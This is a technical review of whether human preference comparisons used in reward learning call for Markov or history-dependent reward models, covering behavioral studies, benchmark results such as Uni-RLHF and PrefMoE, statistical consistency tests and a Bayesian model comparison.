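*Preferences for Sequences of Outcomes* (Loewenstein and Prelec, 1993) asked people to choose between sequences they had not yet experienced, which rules out memory as an explanation. In one question, 48 people had to schedule one weekend with an abrasive aunt and another with former colleagues they liked. When the weekends were a week apart, 90% wanted to see the aunt first.

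As with the order of washing and cooking, a strict preference here rules out any undiscounted Markov reward. With a discount factor below 1, anyone who likes the colleagues better should want to see them first. A factor above 1 would explain wanting to see the aunt first, but the preference should then be stronger when the visits are further apart. Instead, the share who wanted to see the aunt first fell to 52% when six months separated the visits.

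The remaining Markov explanation is that the state includes the date and good company happens to be worth more on some weekends than others. This is contrived, but these questions can't rule it out.

Another of their examples gives only weak evidence against a discounted sum. Of 95 students, 86% preferred a French dinner to a Greek one. Of those who preferred the French dinner, 80% wanted it in one month rather than in two months, but 57% wanted the Greek dinner first if they were getting both. A discounted sum can't produce both majorities. However, if these students had chosen the order at random, there would still have been about an 11% chance that at least 57% put the Greek dinner first, and someone who finds the two restaurants almost equally good might well choose at random.

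An earlier article by Loewenstein, *Anticipation and the Valuation of Delayed Consumption* (1987), comes closest to a proper matched comparison. In it, 37 students answered two questions about dinners on three successive weekends.

| Question | First weekend | Second weekend | Third weekend | Chosen by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | French restaurant | Home | Home | 16% |
| 1 | Home | French restaurant | Home | 84% |
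| 2 | French restaurant | Home | Lobster dinner | 57% |
| 2 | Home | French restaurant | Lobster dinner | 43% |

Both questions ask when to have the French dinner, and the options within each question have the same third weekend. The difference vectors of the two majority answers therefore cancel at every discount factor, even if the state includes the date. A history-dependent reward can fit both answers by making the lobster worth less to someone who had a fancy dinner the week before.

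The percentages correspond to 31 and 21 students, so at least 15 of the 37 gave both majority answers. If every student had a Markov reward and the same link function for both questions, the expected total would be 37 answers out of 74. The actual total was 52, which would happen less than once in a thousand times under those assumptions.

The evidence against a Markov reward is much weaker without the assumption of a shared link. If the second question was harder and everyone guessed on it, 21 or more of the 37 students would choose the early French dinner about 26% of the time. The study therefore rejects a Markov reward with a shared link, but not a Markov reward combined with guessing on the second question. Asking each student both questions several times would have distinguished these explanations.

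### A delivery game with a known reward

*Models of human preference for learning reward functions* collected comparisons for a game in which a van drives around a ten-by-ten grid. Each move costs a dollar or two depending on the road surface, coins and roadblocks change the amount, reaching the destination earns $50, and hitting a sheep loses $50. Workers on the crowdsourcing site Mechanical Turk learned these amounts by playing, then each judged 40 to 50 pairs of short clips. The final dataset has 1,812 answers from 50 people, excluding those who had misunderstood the game.

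The paper compares two models of these answers. One assumes that people prefer the clip that earns more money, and the other that they prefer the clip with better decisions, measured by regret. The only fitted parameter was the scale of the reward. On held-out answers, the average cross-entropy loss was 0.62 for money earned and 0.57 for regret, compared with 0.69 for a coin toss. The models therefore gave the actual answers geometric mean probabilities of 54% and 57%, so neither was a good predictor.

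The paper also grouped pairs by the difference between the two clips' earnings. Within these groups, people still tended to prefer the clip whose final position was better relative to its starting position, with a rank correlation of about 0.3 or higher (p < 0.0001).

This is good evidence that people care about more than the money earned during the clip, but it isn't evidence against a Markov reward. The study tested only the reward that people had been taught, and as noted earlier, a different Markov reward can reproduce a ranking by regret.

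*SP3O* (2026) proposes a model between the two, in which people extrapolate beyond the end of a clip but may not know the best way to continue. This model also describes what the viewer expects to happen next, not how earlier steps change the value of later ones.

### Reward models with memory

Machine-learning papers usually argue for history-dependent rewards by showing that a model with memory does better than one without. Early and colleagues control this comparison well. Their Markov baseline differs from the models with memory only in lacking memory, and they measure error on held-out trajectories. The advantage also survives a lot of label noise. On nearly every measure, they had to swap at least 30% of the labels before their best model did as badly as the Markov one did with clean labels. But the labels were synthetic, so these results give no information about people's judgments.

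Kim and colleagues labeled the data themselves, comparing three-second clips and making 100 to 1,000 comparisons per task. Memory is not the only difference between their transformer and the Markov baseline. The baseline is a small two-layer network, and the transformer also gives each step a weight that depends on the whole clip, including later steps. They report the scores of agents trained on each reward, but not how well the models predict held-out comparisons.

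They also trained the same models on labels from a script that always prefers the clip with the higher sum of task rewards. A Markov reward fits these labels by construction, so they serve as a control. The rounded average scores were as follows.

| Tasks | Labels | Markov reward | Recurrent network | Transformer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mazes | Human | 20 | 24 | 49 |
| Mazes | Script | 26 | 39 | 50 |
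| Hopping and walking | Human | 62 | 71 | 84 |
| Hopping and walking | Script | 80 | 86 | 80 |
| Robot arm | Human | 73 | 69 | 75 |
| Robot arm | Script | 77 | 73 | 78 |

On the mazes, the transformer's lead over the Markov reward was 29 points with human labels and 24 with the script's labels, which are Markov. Most of the lead with human labels therefore can't be evidence that human judgments depend on history. Kim and colleagues suggest that the transformer's rewards are easier for an agent to learn from, even when the labels are Markov.

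A better Markov baseline removed the transformer's lead on the hopping and walking tasks. These tasks had looked more promising because the transformer led by 21 points with human labels and by less than one with the script's. *Inverse Preference Learning* (2023) trained a carefully tuned Markov reward on the same human labels, adding shorter sections of each clip to get more out of the data. This reward averaged 88 on these four tasks, against 84 for the transformer, and 80 against 75 on the robot arm. It beat the transformer's published score on five of the eight tasks. The study did not include the mazes.

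Kim and colleagues also found that people often disagreed with the script. In one example, the script gives a higher ranking to a simulated ant that is closer to the goal but has flipped onto its back. Labelers had instructions to mark down ants that had fallen or were heading the wrong way. Posture and velocity are part of the ant's current state, so a Markov reward can include both. The disagreement shows that the script's reward omits things people care about, but not that those things depend on history.

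### Why agents' scores are poor evidence

Two reward functions can fit the comparisons equally well but produce agents with very different scores. *Models of human preference for learning reward functions* gives the example of a task with a reward of −1 per step until the agent reaches a goal. Adding 2 to every reward doesn't change the predicted preferences between clips of equal length, but the agent now earns +1 per step and does best by never reaching the goal.

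This matters for the hopping and walking tasks, where an episode ends if the robot falls. *Hindsight Preference Learning for Offline Preference-based Reinforcement Learning* (2024) reports that agents did much worse on some of these tasks unless the reward network had a suitable output function. The one used for the hopper and the walker prevents negative rewards. Kim and colleagues' Markov baseline had no such function, which may have contributed to its low scores.

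Later work with new labels has not settled the question. *Uni-RLHF* (Yuan, Hao and colleagues, 2024) collected a public set of comparisons from about 100 crowd workers with no background in robotics. With the training algorithm that Kim and colleagues used, the Markov reward and the transformer scored almost the same on the mazes (55.9 and 56.1, respectively). The Markov reward scored higher on hopping, walking and running tasks, 73.3 to 69.1. With two other training algorithms, the transformer had the higher average on every group of tasks.

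In 2026, the PrefMoE experiments by Yuan and colleagues (a different group) used labels from this collection and the same training algorithm, but with a newer transformer. The two sets of experiments had conflicting results on two of the tasks.

| Task | Markov reward, 2024 | Transformer, 2024 | Markov reward, 2026 | Transformer, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper, recordings of mixed quality | 87.1 | 22.7 | 27.5 | 78.6 |
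| Large maze | 49.9 | 44.6 | 6.4 | 36.8 |

The 2026 paper attributes the Markov reward's failure on the large maze to its lack of memory and argues that cleaner labels could not fix the problem. The score of 49.9 from the earlier experiments is hard to reconcile with that explanation. Details of the reward network and its training evidently matter more here than whether the reward has memory.

The PrefMoE experiments are more informative about disagreement between labelers. Replacing the transformer's single reward with a mixture of four raised the average score on the hopping, walking and running tasks from 77.4 to 84.3 when 100 people provided the labels, but made almost no difference when 10 did. Both versions can use history, so differences between people explain the improvement better than history does.

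*PrefMMT* (2024), which introduced the newer transformer, is only partly independent of the original study because it reuses Kim and colleagues' labels for the maze, hopping and walking tasks. It collects new labels only for robot-arm tasks.

A fairer experiment would train the same transformer twice on human comparisons, once using every step of the clip so far and once using only the current step, and compare how well the two versions predict held-out answers. Repeating this with labels that a script generates from a Markov reward would show how much of any difference comes from the network itself. None of these papers reports such an experiment.

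### Which data sets could support a consistency test

The delivery game is the best public candidate. Its states are discrete and its transitions are deterministic. With 100 squares and four moves, there are at most 400 unknown rewards, so the 1,812 answers could be inconsistent, although an analyst would need to compute the rank of the difference vectors and count how often pairs recur. The study's description gives no indication that it included matched comparisons by design or asked anyone the same question twice.

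The analyst should assign a separate reward to every combination of square and move. A reward based only on features such as coins and road surfaces would have fewer unknowns, but people who judge the quality of decisions could then fail the test for reasons unrelated to history.

No participant answered enough questions to be tested individually, so the analyst would have to pool answers across participants. Pooling is less risky than usual here because everyone learned the same dollar amounts. For the same reason, consistent answers would be weak evidence about what people want when they haven't been taught a Markov reward.

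Kim and colleagues' comparisons are unsuitable for this test because they drew clips at random from recordings with continuous states, so the linear program could hardly fail to find a consistent reward function. The Uni-RLHF collection is much larger, with more than 15 million steps across 30 tasks, but most of its tasks have the same problem. An analyst could merge similar states, as described earlier, for example by recording only the ant's corridor, direction and posture.

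Some newer studies control the comparisons more tightly. In *Reason-guided Human Reward Modeling for Preference-based Reinforcement Learning* (2026), both clips in a pair have the same start, goal and obstacles, and labelers also give reasons for their choice. These reasons could help explain a reversal, for instance if a labeler mentions an early detour. But giving both clips the same start and goal does not by itself produce matched comparisons.

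Researchers could collect such data with the existing Uni-RLHF labeling platform, which lets them choose which pairs people see. They could upload a list of matched comparisons and include each one several times.

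## When the evidence justifies a history-dependent model

The person training the robot has to choose a reward model after running the consistency test. If the data pass, the choice depends on how likely the test was to detect a history-dependent labeler. If the test rejects consistency, the choice depends on what kind of contradiction caused the rejection.

### Four outcomes

| Outcome | What it supports | Sensible next step |
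|---|---|---|
| Pass with high power | Any effect of history is probably too small for the test to detect | Fit a Markov reward |
| Pass with low power | Almost nothing about the labeler | Collect matched comparisons if a mistake would be costly |
| Rejection through cycles | No single reward fits, with or without memory | Check the labels and who gave them |
| Rejection through other cancellation failures | A missing state variable or a history-dependent reward, once other causes are ruled out | Look for the missing variable, then consider a model with memory |

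Suppose that for some task 30% of labelers care about history. A test with 90% power and a 5% false-alarm rate passes 10% of them and 95% of the Markov labelers. Among those who pass, only 4% care about history. With 17% power, 27% of those who pass care about history, which is barely below the original 30%. Both the 4% and the 27% depend on which history-dependent labelers the researcher assumed when calculating the power.

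If the Markov model is rejected because the comparisons contain cycles, it is better to improve the labels than to add memory to the reward model. In the Uni-RLHF project, Yuan and colleagues tested two ways to improve labels on a simulated driving task. Crowd workers agreed with experts more often when they saw five worked examples along with the task description. Agreement rose further, to 98%, when the researchers also discarded work that failed a small set of expert-labeled checks. If the cycles come from real disagreement between people, better instructions won't remove them, but a separate reward for each group might.

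### A worked verdict

Three people each choose between a red lid and a blue lid 20 times for a red container and 20 times for a blue one. The software mixes the two questions within each session and randomizes which clip appears on the left, so neither fatigue nor a habit of picking the left clip should produce a false reversal.

| Labeler | Red lid on red container | Red lid on blue container | Equal probabilities, z | No reversal, one-sided p |
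|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 17 of 20 | 6 of 20 | 3.5 | 6% |
| Second | 16 of 20 | 7 of 20 | 2.9 | 13% |
| Third | 15 of 20 | 8 of 20 | 2.2 | 25% |
| All three | 48 of 60 | 21 of 60 | 5.0 | 1.4% |

The pooled shares are 80% and 35%. The gap is five times its standard error, and a gap that large would occur less than one time in a million if the two probabilities were equal. This rules out a Markov reward with a shared link.

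The link-free test depends on the weaker of the two opposite majorities, the 39 of 60 answers for the blue lid on the blue container. A fair coin flipped 60 times would land heads at least 39 times with probability 1.4%, so this test also rejects a Markov reward at the 5% level.

Pooled answers can show a reversal that no individual has, but that is unlikely here because all three people lean toward the matching lid on both containers. A test of each person's row also rejects equal probabilities. However, no individual's reversal is significant, and combining the three p-values with Fisher's method gives a combined p-value of about 0.05.

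A Markov reward with a shared link is untenable, and at least one of these labelers probably reverses their preference. If one person answered each question 67 times, which would take about ten minutes, the link-free test would have 80% power to confirm this.

Whether this matters for the robot depends on who chooses the container. Under the logistic link, the red lid's reward is 1.39 higher than the other lid's on red containers and 0.62 lower on blue ones. A Markov fit pools the two cases, where support for the red lid averages 57.5%, so a robot using it puts the red lid on every container. If containers arrive in random colors, the robot loses 0.62 in reward on each blue one. If the robot chooses the container, and the labelers prefer a red container whichever lid follows, the best lunch is a red lid on a red container, and the robot would also choose it under the Markov reward.

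The Markov reward can also get the container wrong. Suppose RR beats BR by 0.8. The utilities are then 0.8 for RR, 0.62 for BB, 0 for BR and −0.59 for RB. If the four pairs that differ in one color have equal numbers of labels, the Markov fit favors the blue container and the red lid (BR), which ranks third out of four.

### Adding the color or adding memory

In this case the analyst knows that the state in room two lacks the container's color. Adding it gives the reward one more free parameter, the interaction, and an ordinary agent can learn from the resulting reward if it also observes the color. If it doesn't, its best policy may need memory, which *Dueling RL* (2021) describes as one of the main sources of technical complexity in its setting.

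A model with memory makes more sense when nobody can name the missing variable. The best of the networks that Early and colleagues trained condenses the trajectory so far into two numbers, which the agent receives along with the state. Agents given the true reward but no information about history did poorly on their tasks. Agents with the learned summary came close to agents given both the true reward and the true hidden information, and did better on two of the five tasks. On the key-and-treasure task, the summaries formed separate clusters for trajectories with and without the key. An analyst who sees such clusters may be able to replace the network with a single extra state variable. However, the researchers knew in advance that two numbers were enough for their tasks, and two may not be enough for real labelers' preferences.

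Giving the agent memory doesn't always help. For their main results, Kim and colleagues trained agents that saw only the current state, even when the reward depended on history. When they also gave the agent the previous step's predicted reward, the transformer's average score fell from 49 to 38 on the mazes and from 84 to 77 on hopping and walking. They suspect the scores fell because earlier researchers had tuned the training settings for agents without memory.

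A reward model with memory can also introduce a history dependence that no labeler has. Tu and colleagues trained a transformer on 200-step clips and used it to score a 712-step episode of a hopping robot. For the first 600 steps, its rewards repeated roughly every 200 steps and barely reflected the jumps and landings, while a Markov network's rewards tracked them well. They attribute this to the mismatch in length, because the transformer was never trained on positions beyond step 200 and cutting the episode into 200-step pieces produces the repetition.

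The *reward machine* lies between these two remedies. It is a small set of memory states with rules for moving between them and a reward rule for each. The container task needs two memory states, one for each color. *Active Reward Machine Inference From Raw State Trajectories* (Shehab, Aspeel and Ozay, 2026) establishes what trajectory data are sufficient to learn such a machine without observing its rewards or memory states. Its method reduces the data needed by querying extensions of particular trajectories, but it learns from an agent's policy, not from comparisons. According to *Reinforcement Learning with Stochastic Reward Machines* (2025), several earlier methods for learning these machines are fragile when rewards are noisy, so applying them to noisy comparisons would probably need extra care.

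The remedy also depends on why history matters. Haskell gives conditions under which the required memory splits into a part that affects beliefs and a part that affects tastes. Modeling a labeler who worries that an unwashed container is dirty requires memory that affects beliefs, though better information about cleanliness could replace it. Modeling the matching labeler requires memory that affects tastes.

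### Evidence beyond a rejection

A rejection shows that the Markov model is wrong somewhere, but not that a particular history-dependent model is better. The most direct further evidence is a replication on fresh matched comparisons, which is essential if the analyst found the contradiction by searching existing data. Among 100 matched comparisons judged by Markov labelers, about five will look significant at the 5% level by chance. Fresh labels would reproduce any of these five, in the same direction, in only about one search in eight.

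The fresh comparisons should include new objects as well as new labels. If people who match red with red also match green with green, the model can use a general rule about matching. If they don't, the result may apply only to these lids. About 18 labels per question give the test of equal probabilities 80% power to detect a gap as large as 80% against 35%, but an effect found by searching is usually smaller than it first appeared.

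A history-dependent model should also predict held-out answers better than a Markov model of equal capacity, such as the same network with the earlier steps hidden. The held-out answers should concern trajectories absent from the training data, because a lookup table can reproduce the utilities of trajectories it has already seen. If the container probabilities are 80% and 35%, a Markov model's best average cross-entropy loss is 0.68, barely better than the 0.69 from always predicting 50%. A model with the interaction can reach 0.57. About 130 held-out answers are enough to detect this difference with 80% power.

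A reward model that predicts comparisons more accurately doesn't necessarily train a better agent. *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation* (2024) finds only a weak positive correlation between a reward model's accuracy and the performance of the resulting policy. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (Razin, Wang and colleagues, 2025) identifies one reason for this in language models. Accuracy depends only on whether the reward model ranks outputs correctly, but a language model learns very slowly unless the rewards also differ enough among the outputs it is currently likely to produce. The paper proves that a perfectly accurate reward model can therefore train a language model more slowly than a much less accurate one, and that the best reward model for one language model may not be the best for another.

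Comparing two agents' scores cannot replace comparing predictions. A useful comparison of agents requires putting both rewards on a similar scale, training both agents until they stop improving, and having labelers choose which behavior they prefer. If the two agents behave the same way, the simpler reward is good enough for that task.

### When a violation changes the best policy

Statistical significance is a poor guide to whether a history-dependent model will change behavior. Suppose a red lid's reward is higher than the other lid's by 3 on red containers and by 1 on blue ones, and labelers pick it 95% and 73% of the time. With 100 answers to each question, the gap between these rates is more than four standard errors, so the test rejects a Markov reward with a shared link. But the red lid is still the better choice on both containers, so a robot that has to pick a lid for whatever container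 arrives loses nothing by using the Markov reward.

A small violation can reverse the best policy if it affects many steps. Suppose a cleaning robot can take a muddy shortcut, which the labeler values at 1 because it saves time. The robot then cleans for 200 steps. After the ordinary route, each cleaning step is worth 0.05 more than standing still, but after the shortcut it is worth only 0.04 more because the labeler dislikes the muddy wheels. The recorded state doesn't include the mud.

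| Plan | True utility | Utility under a Markov reward of 0.045 per cleaning step |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary route, then cleaning | 10 | 9 |
| Muddy shortcut, then cleaning | 9 | 10 |

Optimizing the Markov reward leads to the shortcut, which is the worse plan. Yet in matched comparisons of ten steps of cleaning against ten steps of standing still, cleaning scores 0.5 higher after one route and 0.4 higher after the other. Labelers choose cleaning 62% and 60% of the time, and detecting the difference between these rates with 80% power would take about 6,600 answers to each question. Longer clips would help because the difference between the routes grows with every step of cleaning.

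Muslimani and colleagues note that two reward functions can agree on the best policy but rank other behavior differently, so agreement on the best policy isn't always enough. A robot that learns on the job, for example, still makes mistakes and needs a reward that separates minor ones from serious ones. In their study, 11 reinforcement-learning practitioners chose reward functions that led to good policies 41% more often when they had a measure of how well each function agreed with a person's rankings.

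### The burden of proof

The main reason to assume a Markov reward until someone shows otherwise is that an unrestricted history-dependent reward takes more labels to learn and can fit any set of answers that contains no preference cycle. A good fit is therefore not evidence for the history-dependent reward. Abel and colleagues add that computer science, psychology, biology and economics typically treat reward as a measure of the immediate worth of a state of affairs, which a Markov reward can represent if the state description is good enough.

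Bad labels may also reduce the performance of models with memory more than that of Markov models. In the PrefMoE experiments, Yuan and colleagues deliberately flipped some of the labels for hopping, walking and running tasks. Each additional 10% of flipped labels lowered the transformer's score by about 6.8 points, but lowered the score of a Markov reward with a filter for suspect labels by only about 2.5. With 30% flipped, the filtered Markov reward scored 59.8 and the transformer 57.0, although the transformer had led by 10 points before any labels were flipped. The filter may account for much of the difference, which weakens this result as evidence about memory.

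The opposing view is that passing a test with little power does not justify assuming a Markov reward. For example, a kitchen robot may cut bread with a knife, but not if the knife has just cut raw chicken. If none of the clips shows chicken followed by bread, the comparisons will pass every test, and the fitted reward will still reward using the knife. Kim and colleagues also point out that a model with memory can learn a Markov reward by ignoring the history. On this view, choosing such a model requires some extra labels, whereas wrongly choosing a Markov reward builds an error into the model.

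The Markov default is justified if a well-designed test had a good chance of detecting an effect of history and didn't find one. If nobody has tested the history that plausibly matters, the default is only a guess, and the lack of a rejection doesn't make it a better one. But an untested model with memory is no safer in the chicken example, because it has no labels from which to learn the rule.

### Stating the trade in Bayesian terms

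Bayesian model comparison makes explicit the assumptions about probabilities and losses behind the choice between a Markov and a history-dependent reward model. Each model has a prior probability and divides its predicted probability among the comparison answers it allows. A more flexible model allows more answers, so it has to give each one a lower probability on average.

Suppose a labeler who never makes mistakes ranks all four container trajectories without ties. Markov rewards can produce 8 of the 24 possible rankings. If each model assigns equal probability to every ranking it allows, each of those 8 has a probability of 1/8 under the Markov model and 1/24 under the unrestricted one, so observing one of them multiplies the odds in favor of the Markov model by 3. Observing any of the other 16 rules out the Markov model.

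If the labeler compares only RR with RB and RR with BR, both models allow all four sets of answers. If those sets are also equally likely under each model, the answers don't change the odds between the models. *Exact Distinguishability in Non-Markovian Decision Processes* (2026) describes a similar limit for data recorded from an agent. If the agent's policy never leads to a situation where two history-dependent models differ, no amount of data changes the probabilities assigned to them.

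For the 120 lid answers, the Markov model with a shared link has one unknown probability and the alternative has two. If every value from 0 to 1 is equally likely in advance, the Bayes factor in favor of the alternative is about 73,000. Without the shared link, the test is whether the two probabilities lie on opposite sides of one half (a reversal), and the Bayes factor in favor of a reversal is about 97. This raises a 5% prior probability of a reversal to about 84%, and a 30% prior to about 98%. These figures treat the answers as if one person had given them all, so the pooling loophole still applies.

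Weaker results are much less persuasive than their p-values suggest. If the red lid had won 36 of 60 answers on one container and 24 of 60 on the other, the test of equal probabilities would have given a p-value of about 3%, but with the same priors, the data would favor different probabilities by only 2.4 to 1. This ratio depends on the prior, and an analyst who expects history to have a small effect should use a prior concentrated on small differences.

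The last step is to weigh the probabilities by the harm each error would do. A model with memory is the better choice when the odds that history matters exceed the harm from using memory unnecessarily, divided by the harm from wrongly assuming a Markov reward. For the task on which 30% of labelers care about history, memory is worth using after a pass with 90% power only if wrongly assuming a Markov reward would be more than 22 times as harmful as using memory unnecessarily. After a pass with 17% power, the threshold is 2.7 times.

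The cost ratio could easily exceed 2.7 for a kitchen robot that might spread salmonella, but it probably doesn't for one that might put the wrong color of lid on a lunch. When the ratio is hard to estimate, more labels may show which model to use. The 120 answers about lids took six to ten minutes of labeling time, so when someone can name a plausible effect of history and build the matched clips, there is little reason to argue about the default instead of running the test.
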